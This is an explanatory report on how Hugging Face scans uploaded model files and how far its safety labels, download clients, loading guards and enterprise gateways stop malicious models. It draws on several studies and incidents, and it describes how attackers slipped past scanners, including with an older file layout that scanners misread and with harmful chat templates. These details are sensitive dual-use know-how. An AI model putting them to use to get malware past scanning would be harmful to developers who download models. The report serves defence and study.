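The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 still had scans in the queue after three days. A quarantine that waited for every scanner would have kept the file from the public for at least that long. But according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the attacker used an older, TAR-based PyTorch file layout that `torch.load` could read but the scanners could not read properly. If so, the remaining scanners might also have returned "No issue", and the hub would then have released the malware.

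Quarantine would have done little in the other cases. Picklescan failed to flag the nullifAI models, so they would have left quarantine as soon as the scan finished. A delay of a few minutes would have helped with the fake OpenAI repository only if a scanner had then detected the script. Mir2k's harmful templates would have been quarantined as new files, but the scanners did not recognise them as dangerous.

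If the hub holds every file until all the scanners have finished, one company's technical failure could stop thousands of people from publishing. If it releases files after a time limit, an attacker can get a malicious file released by making a scanner stall. Hugging Face could reduce these risks by requiring results only from scanners that can read the file's format and having staff review files that stay in the queue too long.

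### Measures between a label and a ban

GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, usually requires people to log in to see content that attackers are using in live attacks. It disables or removes the content only as a last resort, makes restrictions temporary where it can, and lets owners appeal. It does not try to remove security research permanently just because someone could misuse it.

Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to accept conditions before they get a repository's files, as with one of the models that Stokel-Walker examined. The hub could require the same step for a file in which a scanner had identified harmful behaviour, such as a reverse shell, and keep the ordinary warning for an unusual import. Researchers could still get the file after accepting the conditions, but an automated download would stop until somebody decided whether to accept them. The requirement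 would have applied to the flagged `exec` model that Casey and colleagues found, but not to the Flair model.

The hub can also stop promoting a repository without blocking it, and the content policy already allows staff to unrank content. If Hugging Face had checked where a new repository's likes came from before letting it onto the trending list, it could have noticed the 657 accounts with formulaic names and identified the fake OpenAI repository before it reached first place. An honest publisher kept off the list by mistake would have lost some publicity, but people who already wanted the model could still have downloaded it.

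## Do download tools and loading libraries check the labels?

Download tools and loading libraries don't check the labels during an ordinary download. Hugging Face's download client, huggingface_hub, can request a file's scan result, but only if a programmer writes code to do so. The standard download functions don't fetch the result, print it or refuse a file marked "Unsafe". Trail of Bits describes the hub's warning as a small tag for people browsing the site, and writes that users who download a model have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

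Loading libraries have their own safety settings, which work the same way regardless of the hub's label. A company can also put a gateway between its staff and the hub. Some gateways use the label, while others scan the model again.

### One call, step by step

A single line of Python, `AutoModel.from_pretrained("google-bert/bert-base-cased")`, is enough to load a model with the Transformers library. Transformers works out which files it needs and passes their names to huggingface_hub. In the 2026 source code that Hugging Face wrote for the client, the function `hf_hub_download` then goes through these steps for each file:

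1. It selects the newest version of the repository, unless the programmer has named another.
2. If the programmer gave a full commit identifier and the file is already on the computer, it returns that copy without contacting the hub.
3. Otherwise it requests the file's details. The reply contains the commit identifier, the file's size, its download address and an ETag, a code that changes when the file's contents change.
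4. It stops with an error if the commit identifier, the ETag or the size is missing.
5. It downloads the file, unless the computer already has a copy with the same ETag.
6. It gives Transformers the file's location on the disk, and Transformers opens the file.

The client never checks for a scan result, so it doesn't tell users when the hub has marked a model "Unsafe". It does warn them when the disk has too little free space.

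The function's documentation in Hugging Face's *HfApi Client* lists no option for checking scan results and no error for an unsafe file. The listed errors cover problems such as a missing repository, version or file. The `dry_run` option shows what a download would fetch, but it returns only the file's name, size, commit and location, and whether the file is already on the computer.

Other programs download a whole repository at once with `snapshot_download`. An older version of that function, in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*, gets a list of the files without their security information and passes each name to `hf_hub_download`. The current client can also save a repository's file list. Hugging Face's *tree cache* (2026) defines the saved list, which holds sizes and content identifiers but no scan results. The client can keep this list forever because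 the files in a commit never change, but it would have to refresh saved scan results, which can change when a scanner is updated to recognise a new threat.

Transformers doesn't appear to add its own check. Its `from_pretrained` function has settings for the version, file format and custom code, but no documented setting for the hub's label.

### Files that are already on the computer

The client keeps earlier downloads in a folder called a cache, which can weaken the effect of a takedown. Suppose a company's server loads a model every time it starts, and Hugging Face disables the model's repository. The client's next request for the file's details fails. After most failures of this kind, the client looks in the cache for the requested version and returns that copy if there is one.

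Hugging Face's programmers had good reasons for this. Their code comments mention hub outages, lost access and badly configured networks, none of which should stop a program that already has its files. But a disabled repository probably triggers the same behaviour, so the server could keep loading a malicious model without any message. If the repository is still available and the owner has deleted only the file, the client reports an error instead. A programmer can also set `force_download=True`, which makes the client fetch a new copy or fail.

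Pinning a download to a commit has a similar drawback. It would have protected users from the templates that Mir2k added later, but once the file is in the cache, the client no longer contacts the hub about it. If a scanner flags the file six months later, a company that pinned it won't find out through the download process, so it needs a separate, regular check of its models' labels. A script could also look for takedowns using the `disabled` field in the client's model information.

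### How a program can request the scan result

In *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, a user who downloaded models from the command line asked how to see scan results before downloading a malicious file. The reply pointed to an option called `expand`.

A program can request a scan result for the whole repository or for each file. For the repository, it calls `model_info` with `securityStatus=True` and reads `security_repo_status`. The hub's API also has an endpoint for a repository's security status, which ends in `/scan`. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* lists no way to specify a commit in that request, so it doesn't suit someone who has pinned an older version.

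For individual files, the functions `list_repo_tree` and `get_paths_info` accept `expand=True` and a commit. Each file in the answer then has a `security` field. Hugging Face's documentation gives the result for a settings file in the repository prompthero/openjourney-v4:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `safe` | True | The overall status is "safe" |
| `av_scan` | `virusFound`: False | The antivirus scan found nothing |
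| `pickle_import_scan` | None | There is no pickle result, presumably because the file is not a pickle |

Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* shows how an older version of the client fills in these fields. The client sets `safe` to True only if the hub's status for the file is exactly "safe", so any other status counts as not safe. That version has no separate fields for Guardian, JFrog or VirusTotal, so a program using it could read the overall status but could not tell from these fields which outside company had raised a warning.

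Three details could mislead a programmer:

- Without `expand=True`, the `security` field is None for every file. The same value appears if the hub sends no result, so None never means that a scanner found nothing.
- `get_paths_info` silently ignores a file name that doesn't exist. A program that asks about a misspelled file gets no warning because it gets no answer at all.
- `list_repo_tree` lists only the top folder unless the programmer adds `recursive=True`, so a check without that option would miss files in subfolders.

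Scan results also take more work for the hub to supply. According to the Python documentation, each page holds up to 50 entries with `expand` and up to 1,000 without it. The client fetches further pages automatically, so a listing with 1,000 entries takes 20 requests instead of one. The API specification gives the default as 100 entries, which would halve the number of requests. Hugging Face describes the specification as always up to date, so 100 may be the newer figure.

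### A check that refuses flagged and unscanned files

With these functions, a programmer can make a download depend on the label. The program lists every file at one fixed commit, refuses to continue unless the hub has marked each of them safe, and then downloads that same commit. A short version looks like this:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi, snapshot_download
from huggingface_hub.hf_api import RepoFile

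repo = "publisher/model"
commit = "..."  # the full 40-character identifier

entries = HfApi().list_repo_tree(
    repo, revision=commit, recursive=True, expand=True)
files = [e for e in entries if isinstance(e, RepoFile)]
refused = [f.path for f in files
           if f.security is None or not f.security.safe]

if not files or refused:
    raise RuntimeError(f"Not marked safe: {refused}")

folder = snapshot_download(repo, revision=commit)
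```

Without a fixed commit, the program could download files it hadn't checked, because a publisher could upload a new version between the check and the download. For the same reason, the loading library should open the files in `folder`. If it were given the repository's name instead, it could fetch an unchecked version.

The condition `f.security is None` makes the program refuse files whose scan is pending or has failed. A program that refused only files marked unsafe would let these through, including a malicious file in the first few minutes after it is uploaded.

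The files from the Milan experiment give a rough idea of how well this check would work. If the API had returned the same labels as the page, the check would have blocked five of the seven malicious files, including the Keras exploit with no overall label. It would also have blocked both harmless models with a Lambda layer, and let through the two skops exploits, which the hub had labelled "Safe".

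It would probably refuse the Flair model too, because of its suspicious imports. A company that needs such a model could have someone inspect it, then add an exception. The exception should name the file's hash, which the hub also supplies for large files, so that it doesn't apply to a changed version.

A program may also refuse a download needlessly because of a flagged file that the loading library would never open, such as `training_args.bin`. The `allow_patterns` option of `snapshot_download` limits the download to certain files, for example those ending in .json or .safetensors, so the program can ignore the labels on the rest. It has to use the same patterns for the check and the download, or it could fetch a file it hasn't checked.

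Even a file that passes can fetch something unchecked when it loads. Trail of Bits got a malicious pickle past the hub's scanners that used an import that lets an attacker replace the original model with one from the internet. The program would have checked only the first file's label.

### Should the client check by default?

Few people will write such a check themselves, so Hugging Face could build it into the client. A warning there would reach users who never open the repository page. The client would not need to make an extra request, because the hub could add the file's status to the details it already sends before each download.

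Refusing flagged files by default would be riskier, because every false alarm could break a working program. A program that also refused unscanned files could fail for several minutes after every upload, or for days if a scan stalled.

A printed warning would not break anything, but many downloads run on servers where nobody would see it. Hugging Face could print the warning for everyone and add an option that turns it into an error. Hobbyists would then at least see the label, and companies could enforce it without writing their own code.

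### The guards in loading libraries

After the download, PyTorch and Transformers restrict what a file can do or which file the library opens. These protections don't use the hub's label, so a file marked "Unsafe" can load normally if it stays within the restrictions, and a "Safe" label doesn't guarantee that a file will load.

PyTorch's main protection is `weights_only`, a setting of its loading function, `torch.load`, that has been on by default since version 2.6. When it is on, PyTorch checks every function a pickle would import against a short list of those needed to rebuild weights and simple data. The demonstration pickle described earlier would fail at its first instruction because `exec` is not on the list.

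Unlike the hub's pickle check, this guard doesn't depend on anyone having recognised a function as dangerous. It should also refuse the old TAR-based layout used by the fake Qwen2 model, which the hub's scanners reportedly could not read properly. But it also blocks harmless models with unusual contents. A model like Flair's, which needs functions from its own library, will load only if a programmer approves those functions or turns the setting off, and turning it off restores the original danger.

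Transformers also normally opens the safetensors copy instead of the pickle when a repository has the weights in both formats. This helps many people, since most of the downloads that Kellas and colleagues counted went to repositories with both.

The preference for safetensors does not protect against an attacker who uploads only a pickle, because Transformers then normally loads that file. A programmer can prevent this by setting `use_safetensors=True`, which makes the call fail if there is no safetensors copy.

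The `trust_remote_code` flag is off by default. If a model needs the publisher's own Python code, Transformers prompts the user for permission or stops with an error. It does not inspect the code. The publisher can tell users in the description to turn the flag on, and Transformers will then run whatever code the repository contains.

| Guard | What it stops | What can still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
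| `weights_only` in PyTorch | A pickle that imports a function outside PyTorch's list | Files that another library opens, such as Joblib files |
| Preference for safetensors | Code in a pickle, if there is a safetensors copy | A repository that has only a pickle |
| `use_safetensors=True` | Code in any pickle weights file | Python scripts and chat templates in the repository |
| `trust_remote_code` left off | The repository's own Python code running through Transformers | Code inside a pickle, or a script that the user runs by hand |

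These guards protect against only some of the recent attacks. The repository llama-3.2-1b-tuned had the same password stealer in its Python code and in two pickles, so a user needed both `weights_only` and an unset `trust_remote_code` flag to be protected. No guard in the table would have stopped the fake OpenAI repository, whose description had instructions for people to run a script themselves, or Mir2k's templates, which put a harmful command in the model's answers.

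Keras has a similar setting, safe mode, which can also give users false confidence. Developers fixed flaws in such guards in 2026, so people who rely on them need up-to-date versions of the libraries.

### How companies enforce a verdict

A company can route downloads through a gateway that refuses unwanted models for everyone, since it can't count on every employee to add a check or leave the right settings alone. huggingface_hub makes this fairly easy because it takes the hub's address from a setting called `HF_ENDPOINT`. If an administrator changes that setting to the gateway's address, the same line of Python downloads from the gateway. The download will fail unless the gateway supplies the commit identifier, ETag and size that the client expects.

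An employee could bypass the gateway by changing the setting back or downloading the file with a browser. To prevent this, the company also has to block direct access to the hub on its network for everything except the gateway.

The products get their verdicts from different sources. JFrog's Xray runs its own scans of models on Hugging Face, and JFrog cites MustEr/gpt2-elite as one malicious model it found. A customer that uses Curation to block models may therefore stop its staff from downloading a model that looks safe on Hugging Face's website. The customer can look up the evidence in Catalog.

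Protect AI, the company behind Guardian, is now part of Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks' customers submit a model's address and get a new scan, not just the verdict shown on the hub. The company's *Scanning Models* uses Microsoft's DialoGPT-medium as an example. The service can't fetch private Hugging Face repositories, so customers have to download those models and scan them locally.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, each customer chooses a group of rules and a threshold, and a file passes or fails under those rules. Two companies can therefore get different results for the same file, and either result can differ from Guardian's verdict on the hub.

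A fail result doesn't always block the model. The command-line tool returns an error code for an unsafe model, and an automated process can be set to stop when it gets that code. A company that calls the service from its own Python program has to write the code that rejects the model. If the program only records the result, the model is labeled unsafe but not blocked.

Mend's rechecks in *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* cover only models the hub labeled "unsafe", so they can remove false alarms but can't find malicious models that the hub never flagged. Cloudsmith's quarantine rule also uses the hub's scan results, so it can't catch malicious models that those scans miss.

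Hugging Face sells its own network controls to large organisations. An administrator can block parts of the hub by web address and allow exceptions, such as a few publishers the company trusts. Such a rule depends on who published a model rather than on its scan result, so it would let through a flagged file from an approved publisher. It would have blocked the fake OpenAI repository if the company had approved only OpenAI's real account. It is unclear whether Hugging Face also offers these customers a rule based on the label.

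| Product | Basis for the decision | What happens to an unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog | JFrog's own scan | Curation blocks it |
| Palo Alto Networks | A new scan under the customer's rules | The tool returns an error, or the customer's program has to refuse the model |
| Mend | The hub's "unsafe" label, which Mend then checks | The customer sees whether the warning is right |
| Cloudsmith | The hub's scan results | A rule puts it in quarantine |
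| Hugging Face's network controls | The model's web address | Staff can't open the address |

Apart from the description of `HF_ENDPOINT`, most of this information comes from companies describing products they sell, and their feature lists don't show how many attacks those products stop. The closest independent evidence is the Milan test, in which Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners together flagged more malicious files than either did alone. A company that replaces the hub's label with one vendor's scan could therefore miss attacks the label would have revealed.

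A stricter gateway would require both a pass from its own scanner and a "Safe" label from the hub. It would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms, so the company would need staff to review exceptions.

### Ollama and LM Studio

Many people run models without writing Python, using a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Both can fetch GGUF models from Hugging Face without the user opening the repository page. To show the hub's warning, the program would have to request the scan result separately and display it. It is unclear whether either program does this.

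PyTorch's `weights_only` setting does not protect GGUF users, because a GGUF file is not a pickle. Their main risks are harmful chat templates and flaws in the program that reads the file. Showing users the hub's label would probably have made no difference in the Mir2k and timdedid campaigns, because the hub is not known to have put a warning on any of the five repositories. Users would have had a better chance of noticing the attack if their program had displayed the chat template before first use or reported that it had changed since the last download.

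## Do people notice the labels and act on them?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the hub's labels change what people download. A researcher could compare a model's downloads before and after the hub adds a warning, or show visitors different warnings and count how many still download the file.

The before-and-after comparison needs a control group, because downloads also fall when a newer model comes out. When the hub adds a scanner, as it did with JFrog's in March 2025, files that have not changed can get a new label. A researcher could then compare downloads of the newly flagged models with those of similar models that stayed unflagged. If the flagged models lost more downloads, the label would be the likely reason. But the totals include servers that fetch the same model every time they start, so a label could put off most new visitors and barely change the count.

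Hugging Face could run the experiment itself by showing half of its visitors the current badge and the other half a warning page that they had to click through. Both groups would still be warned, since withholding warnings would put visitors at risk.

Without such a test, the best available evidence is indirect and comes from public code, a small survey, scans of uploads, and forum questions.

### Flagged models in public code

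Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for signs that developers use models the scanners have flagged. They took the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed in January 2026 as having a security problem, and searched for those names on GitHub and Hugging Face.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
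| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Spaces, the applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |
| As the starting point for other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| GitHub projects that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

The most popular example, apart from a test model, is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. One of those repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks that uses the model in its Hugging Face plug-in.

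These figures show that some developers still use flagged models, but not whether flags discourage others, because the data don't record when a developer sees a warning and chooses another model. To estimate that effect, the researchers would need the same count for similar models without a flag. If 40% of those appeared on GitHub, the flags might be putting many developers off. If the figure were also 22%, the flags would seem to make no difference.

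The sentiment model dates from 2023 and Protect AI's report on it from 2024, so some developers may also have chosen the model before the report came out. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is one of Hugging Face's own, and developers use it mainly for automated software tests.

To get closer to actual use, Nguyen and colleagues examined how the code opened the models. They left out test files and kept only Python, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories. In the loading libraries they studied most closely, they found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its reported problem, and they judged 553 of them unsafe. In 272 cases the developer had used a function that, by the researchers' account, has no protective setting, and in another 261 the developer had omitted such a setting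 or turned it off.

The figure of 553 is probably too high. It includes calls to `torch.load` that don't set `weights_only`, although newer versions of PyTorch turn that protection on by default. It also includes 16 Keras calls that don't set safe mode, which is on by default for the current Keras format. A developer who leaves these settings alone may be protected without knowing it. The 48 places where the code explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code` are clearer cases.

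The researchers also searched for recurring patterns in the code around each model's name. Many programs checked a condition, such as whether a copy of the model was already on the computer, but none of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or publisher. The method kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each loading library, so it could have missed a few developers who made these checks. It would also miss anyone who read the label on the website before writing the code.

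Some developers may have seen the warning and correctly decided that it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues took Protect AI's findings as given, and Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose. If most flagged models are harmless, as JFrog found for pickle files in early 2025, most developers who used one came to no harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may put performance and convenience first or not know enough about the risks, and recommend surveys to find out.

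### A survey of 53 practitioners

The Milan researchers who tested the hub's scanners also ran a survey, which they report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. They did not say that the survey was about security, to see whether people would raise the subject themselves. Sixty-two people completed it, but the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared a model before. Nine of them worked mainly in cybersecurity and 33 in machine learning or AI.

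The survey asked 53 people whether loading models from a hub with several security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would change how comfortable they felt. Thirty-nine (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable. Even if they had been a random sample of practitioners, a group this small would mean the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

Respondents also rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running four short Python scripts that loaded a shared model. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed in the `weights_only` setting. Anyone who felt uneasy could choose reasons from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and security, or write their own.

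| Script | Average comfort | Respondents worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 |

The researchers tested both increases with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain. For Keras, p was 3.14 × 10⁻⁹, meaning chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about three times in a billion. For PyTorch, p was 0.0054, or about five times in a thousand. The effect sizes were 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the largest possible.

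The names of the settings may explain part of the gap between the two libraries. With the protection off, both can run an attacker's code, yet 44 people worried about this when they read Keras's `safe_mode=False` and only 28 when they read PyTorch's `weights_only=False`. The word "safe" suggests a possible danger, while "weights only" means little to someone who doesn't already know about it. The researchers also suggest that the safer PyTorch option may have seemed to carry a new risk, because they had told respondents that it required getting the model's code separately.

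Safe mode reassured people more than it should have. Only four of the 44 respondents from outside cybersecurity worried about arbitrary code when safe mode was on, although the same researchers had found several ways around that setting. When they reported one of these flaws, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode "as a security boundary". A "Safe" badge on the hub could also mislead people when no scanner has been able to read the file.

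The researchers describe their results as indicative rather than representative, because so few people took part. The hub question mentioned Hugging Face and its scanners together, so some respondents may have been thinking of the company's reputation. Respondents had also just read four scripts with security settings, which probably made them think about security.

More importantly, the survey measured how comfortable respondents said they felt, and none of them had to decide whether to download anything. A person might feel reassured by a hub's scanners and still read the code before running it. Respondents also never saw an "Unsafe" label, so the survey is better evidence that scanning reassures people than that a warning stops them from downloading a file.

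### What people keep uploading

A much larger study covers the people who publish models. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets over three months with MalHug, a scanner they had built for the purpose. They worked from a copy of Hugging Face's public files kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

MalHug starts with a list of risky functions, as the hub's pickle check does. When it finds one in a model, it turns the pickle's instructions back into readable Python and extracts the suspicious code. It then traces how data moves through that code. A program that sends the user's login name to an unknown website is probably harmful, though reading the name or contacting a website is not necessarily harmful on its own. MalHug also looks for known patterns of malicious commands. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

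The researchers identified 91 malicious models, or about one in every 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or related formats, and 15 were Keras models with harmful Lambda layers. The researchers also found nine malicious dataset scripts, which are small programs that prepare a dataset for use. One, in the repository Besthpz/best, stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. Some of the 100 malicious files were only demonstrations by other researchers.

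`getattr` was far more common, making up 91.2% of all the risky functions and operations MalHug listed, with 3,775 cases in models and 456 in dataset scripts. Zhao and colleagues note that people used it this often "despite Huggingface's clear 'unsafe' label". They checked what the function was fetching and found no malicious use.

The study counted files on the hub, not downloads, so the 91.2% shows what uploaders keep publishing. It doesn't show whether downloaders who see the label ignore it. Also, the label could apply only to the models, because the hub's pickle check doesn't read dataset scripts.

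Even for uploaders, the figure is weak evidence of whether they noticed the label. The library that saves the model usually adds `getattr`, and the uploader may have no simple way to remove it. An uploader who knows the model is harmless also has little reason to withdraw it.

The result helps explain how people might come to stop heeding the label. Anyone who checked these warnings one by one would have found thousands of harmless uses of `getattr`. By comparison, MalHug's list for models had only 27 uses of `exec` and 18 of `os.system` or its equivalent, the functions an attacker is most likely to want.

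### When publishers answer the label

Some publishers notice the warning and dispute it on their pages. Bingsu/adetailer is a collection of models that find faces, hands, people and clothes in pictures. Its publisher explains on the Hugging Face page that the hub classifies `getattr` as dangerous, so any model in the collection that uses this function counts as unsafe. The publisher adds that the official Ultralytics library created all the files and that "it's okay to use files downloaded from a trusted source".

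Visitors to the Bingsu/adetailer repository get opposite recommendations from the scan report and the publisher. Palo Alto Networks' report, *Bingsu / adetailer*, dated November 2024, lists one threat type as "Unsafe" and another as "Suspicious", while the publisher says the flagged file is harmless. Mend's researchers later agreed with the publisher. But an attacker could put the same explanation on a malicious model's page, and a visitor who can't inspect the file couldn't tell which explanation was true. Mentioning an official library doesn't guarantee that a file is safe either. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody put cryptocurrency-mining malware into the Ultralytics library itself.

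Visitors who often read explanations like this one and find them convincing may learn to trust the publisher over the label. That would help honest publishers, but also people like the creator of the fake OpenAI repository, who instructed visitors to run the malware.

Download counts for popular flagged models, such as Flair, are also hard to interpret. High counts show that the warning didn't deter everyone, but they don't show how many people saw it or how many would have downloaded the model without it.

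### What people ask

Forum discussions show that at least some people notice the labels and don't know what to do about them. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12, a student, had built a recommendation system that included a 485 MB pickle the hub had marked unsafe. The student asked whether Hugging Face would close the account, but not whether the file could harm anyone.

A reply, apparently from Hugging Face's staff, explained that the label was only a warning to users and the owner, and repeated the documentation's advice to remove the file. This didn't help the student, who answered that the application was part of a university project and would stop working without the file. The student then asked whether Hugging Face would delete the file automatically if it stayed.

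In *pickle import detected in some model*, a user called lonewolf37 asked whether files in lllyasviel/sd_control_collection, a repository with more than 1,400 likes, were safe after the hub marked them as containing pickle imports. The mark only shows that the hub found imports to list, so the user noticed it and was worried but couldn't tell from it whether the files were safe.

CIRCL's staff had a similar problem in *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, where they disputed a warning but didn't know where to report it. The person who asked for scan results in *Is there any way to get model scan results* already knew about the labels and wanted to see them from the command line. These four cases can't show how common each reaction is, because people who never notice a label, or who see it and choose another model, have no reason to write about it.

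A larger collection of discussions concerns `trust_remote_code`, the option a user must turn on before Transformers runs a repository's own Python code. This option interrupts users and requires them to make a decision about risk, although it is not a scan label. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 600 posts from GitHub, Stack Overflow and the hubs' forums by the concern they expressed.

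Some developers refused to turn the option on because of company policy or fear of malicious code. Developers frequently avoided needing it by copying the repository, editing the model's files by hand or changing the library itself. Others treated the option as a technical obstacle and complained that the model wouldn't load or that they couldn't find where to put the setting.

Many had misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Some thought the option only let Transformers read a model's descriptive information, when it actually lets the repository's code run. Others confused it with pinning a download to a particular version. A person with either belief could read the request and approve it without knowing the risk.

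Two of the researchers sorted the posts into these categories by judgement, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A more senior colleague settled the differences. The posts also come from people who had a problem, so they probably show more confusion than ordinary users would.

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that hubs should do more than show passive warnings. They recommend running untrusted code in a restricted environment by default and showing a summary of the risks when someone loads a model.

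### Lessons from warnings in other software

Web browsers offer much better evidence about warnings because their makers can record what people do. A browser may show a passive warning, such as a small symbol beside the address, or an interrupting one that covers the page until the user makes a choice. The hub's badge is passive, since a visitor can download the file without looking at the badge.

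Egelman, Cranor and Hong compared interrupting and passive warnings in *You've Been Warned* (2008), a laboratory study in which 60 people received simulated phishing messages. Of the participants who saw an interrupting warning, 79% heeded it, while only one person heeded the passive warning.

Warnings that interrupt people do not always stop them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in the field. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a problem with a website's encrypted connection. A warning's design and the situation in which it appears can therefore matter as much as whether it interrupts.

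One reason people continue past warnings is habituation, meaning they respond less to a signal the more often they see it without consequences. Somebody who has dismissed twenty harmless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. A warning that interrupts people is harder to overlook than a badge, but they can get used to it too, and its false alarms take more of their time.

The hub's many harmless `getattr` warnings seem likely to make people take warnings less seriously. When JFrog joined the hub, it wrote that false alarms "desensitize teams to real threats", and the Milan researchers warned of alert fatigue after harmless Lambda layers set off two scanners. Both claims are plausible, but neither JFrog nor the Milan team measured how people's reactions changed over time.

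This suggests that Hugging Face should interrupt people only for its most reliable findings. If every visitor to the Bingsu repository had to get past a warning page, people would learn to click through it. Most visitors would rarely see a page reserved for files in which a scanner had found a reverse shell, and its warning would usually be correct.

Tools for installing ordinary software are a closer comparison than browsers. Programmers can run npm audit or pip-audit to check their project's packages for known flaws, and GitHub's Dependabot can alert them when a new flaw affects a package they already use. These warnings appear where programmers are working and can arrive long after they chose the package. Nguyen and colleagues write that comparable tools for models are missing or immature, and suggest that a download function such as `hf_hub_download` should warn users or require approval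 before it fetches a flagged model.

The comparison with browsers is weaker when software does the downloading. A browser can stop a person who is about to open a dangerous page, and that person can usually go elsewhere easily. When a server fetches a model, there may be nobody to read the warning, and if the server waits for an answer, the service that depends on the model stops too.

The timing of the decision also differs. A person browsing the web decides again at each warning, while a developer chooses a model once and writes its name into a program that may run for years, regardless of any labels the hub adds later.

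A rule that automatically refuses flagged files avoids the problem of people getting used to warnings and ignoring them. But a programmer who is tired of false alarms can turn the rule off, which disables it for every later download and for everyone else who runs the program. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of ViTa, a public project whose code downloads a flagged model and opens it with `weights_only=False`. Anyone who runs that code loads the model without PyTorch's main protection, even if they have never seen the label.

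## What do other model hubs do?

Most other hubs don't say publicly that they scan uploads. In 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compared Hugging Face with Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub, which had all ranked among the most popular hubs in a 2022 survey by the data-science site Kaggle. It found documented scanning only at Hugging Face.

Kaggle Models lets users upload models publicly or privately. TensorFlow Hub began as a separate collection of models from Google and the community. It moved to Kaggle in 2023, so its publishers now upload there. Keras Hub offers ready-made models in the .keras format.

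PyTorch Hub loads models from developers' GitHub repositories instead of storing them itself. Each repository includes a short script called `hubconf.py`, and the function `torch.hub.load` downloads the repository and runs its loading code. The PyTorch team reviews additions to an official list of models, but the function also loads models from public repositories that aren't on the list.

### The January 2026 study of five platforms

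Siddiq and colleagues, who analyzed the forum posts about `trust_remote_code` discussed above, also compared model hubs. They started from an earlier list of 15 hubs and kept those that were public, let researchers retrieve information about every model, worked with standard loading functions and allowed models to include custom code. The five that qualified were Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models.

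The researchers used tags and file names to look for repositories with custom code. They then traced which of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and kept those 67,009 files. They searched them for risky code with several programs, including Bandit and Semgrep, which look for known kinds of programming weakness. The last two columns below show the share of repositories with custom code in which each program found something.

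| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |

These figures are a poor guide to which hub is safest. OpenCSG looks far worse than ModelScope in Bandit's results but better in Semgrep's. Most of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which check a programmer's assumptions and are rarely dangerous. The figures for PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab also come from very few repositories.

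The team also ran ClamAV, picklescan and two other model scanners on the repositories. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mainly inspect saved model files. The team did not establish that any of it was malicious code, so the scanners may have had no attack to find. Still, a hub that copied Hugging Face's pickle check would gain little protection against harmful Python scripts.

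A scanner that searches scripts for malware patterns would need a lot of tuning. The researchers tried one, YARA, with 7,657 public rules, and it matched 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of its matches there were for the marker of a 3D-drawing file format, which is not a sign of malware.

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards on five platforms by reading each one's documentation and, where they could, its source code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning, and none of the five ran custom code in a restricted environment while a model loaded.

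OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before accepting it. PyTorch's software can prompt users to confirm that they trust a repository before running its code, but the prompt gives them no evidence about what the code does. The Milan team wrote that PyTorch Hub had no protection of its own, which is consistent with the existence of this prompt if it counts as part of the software and not the hub.

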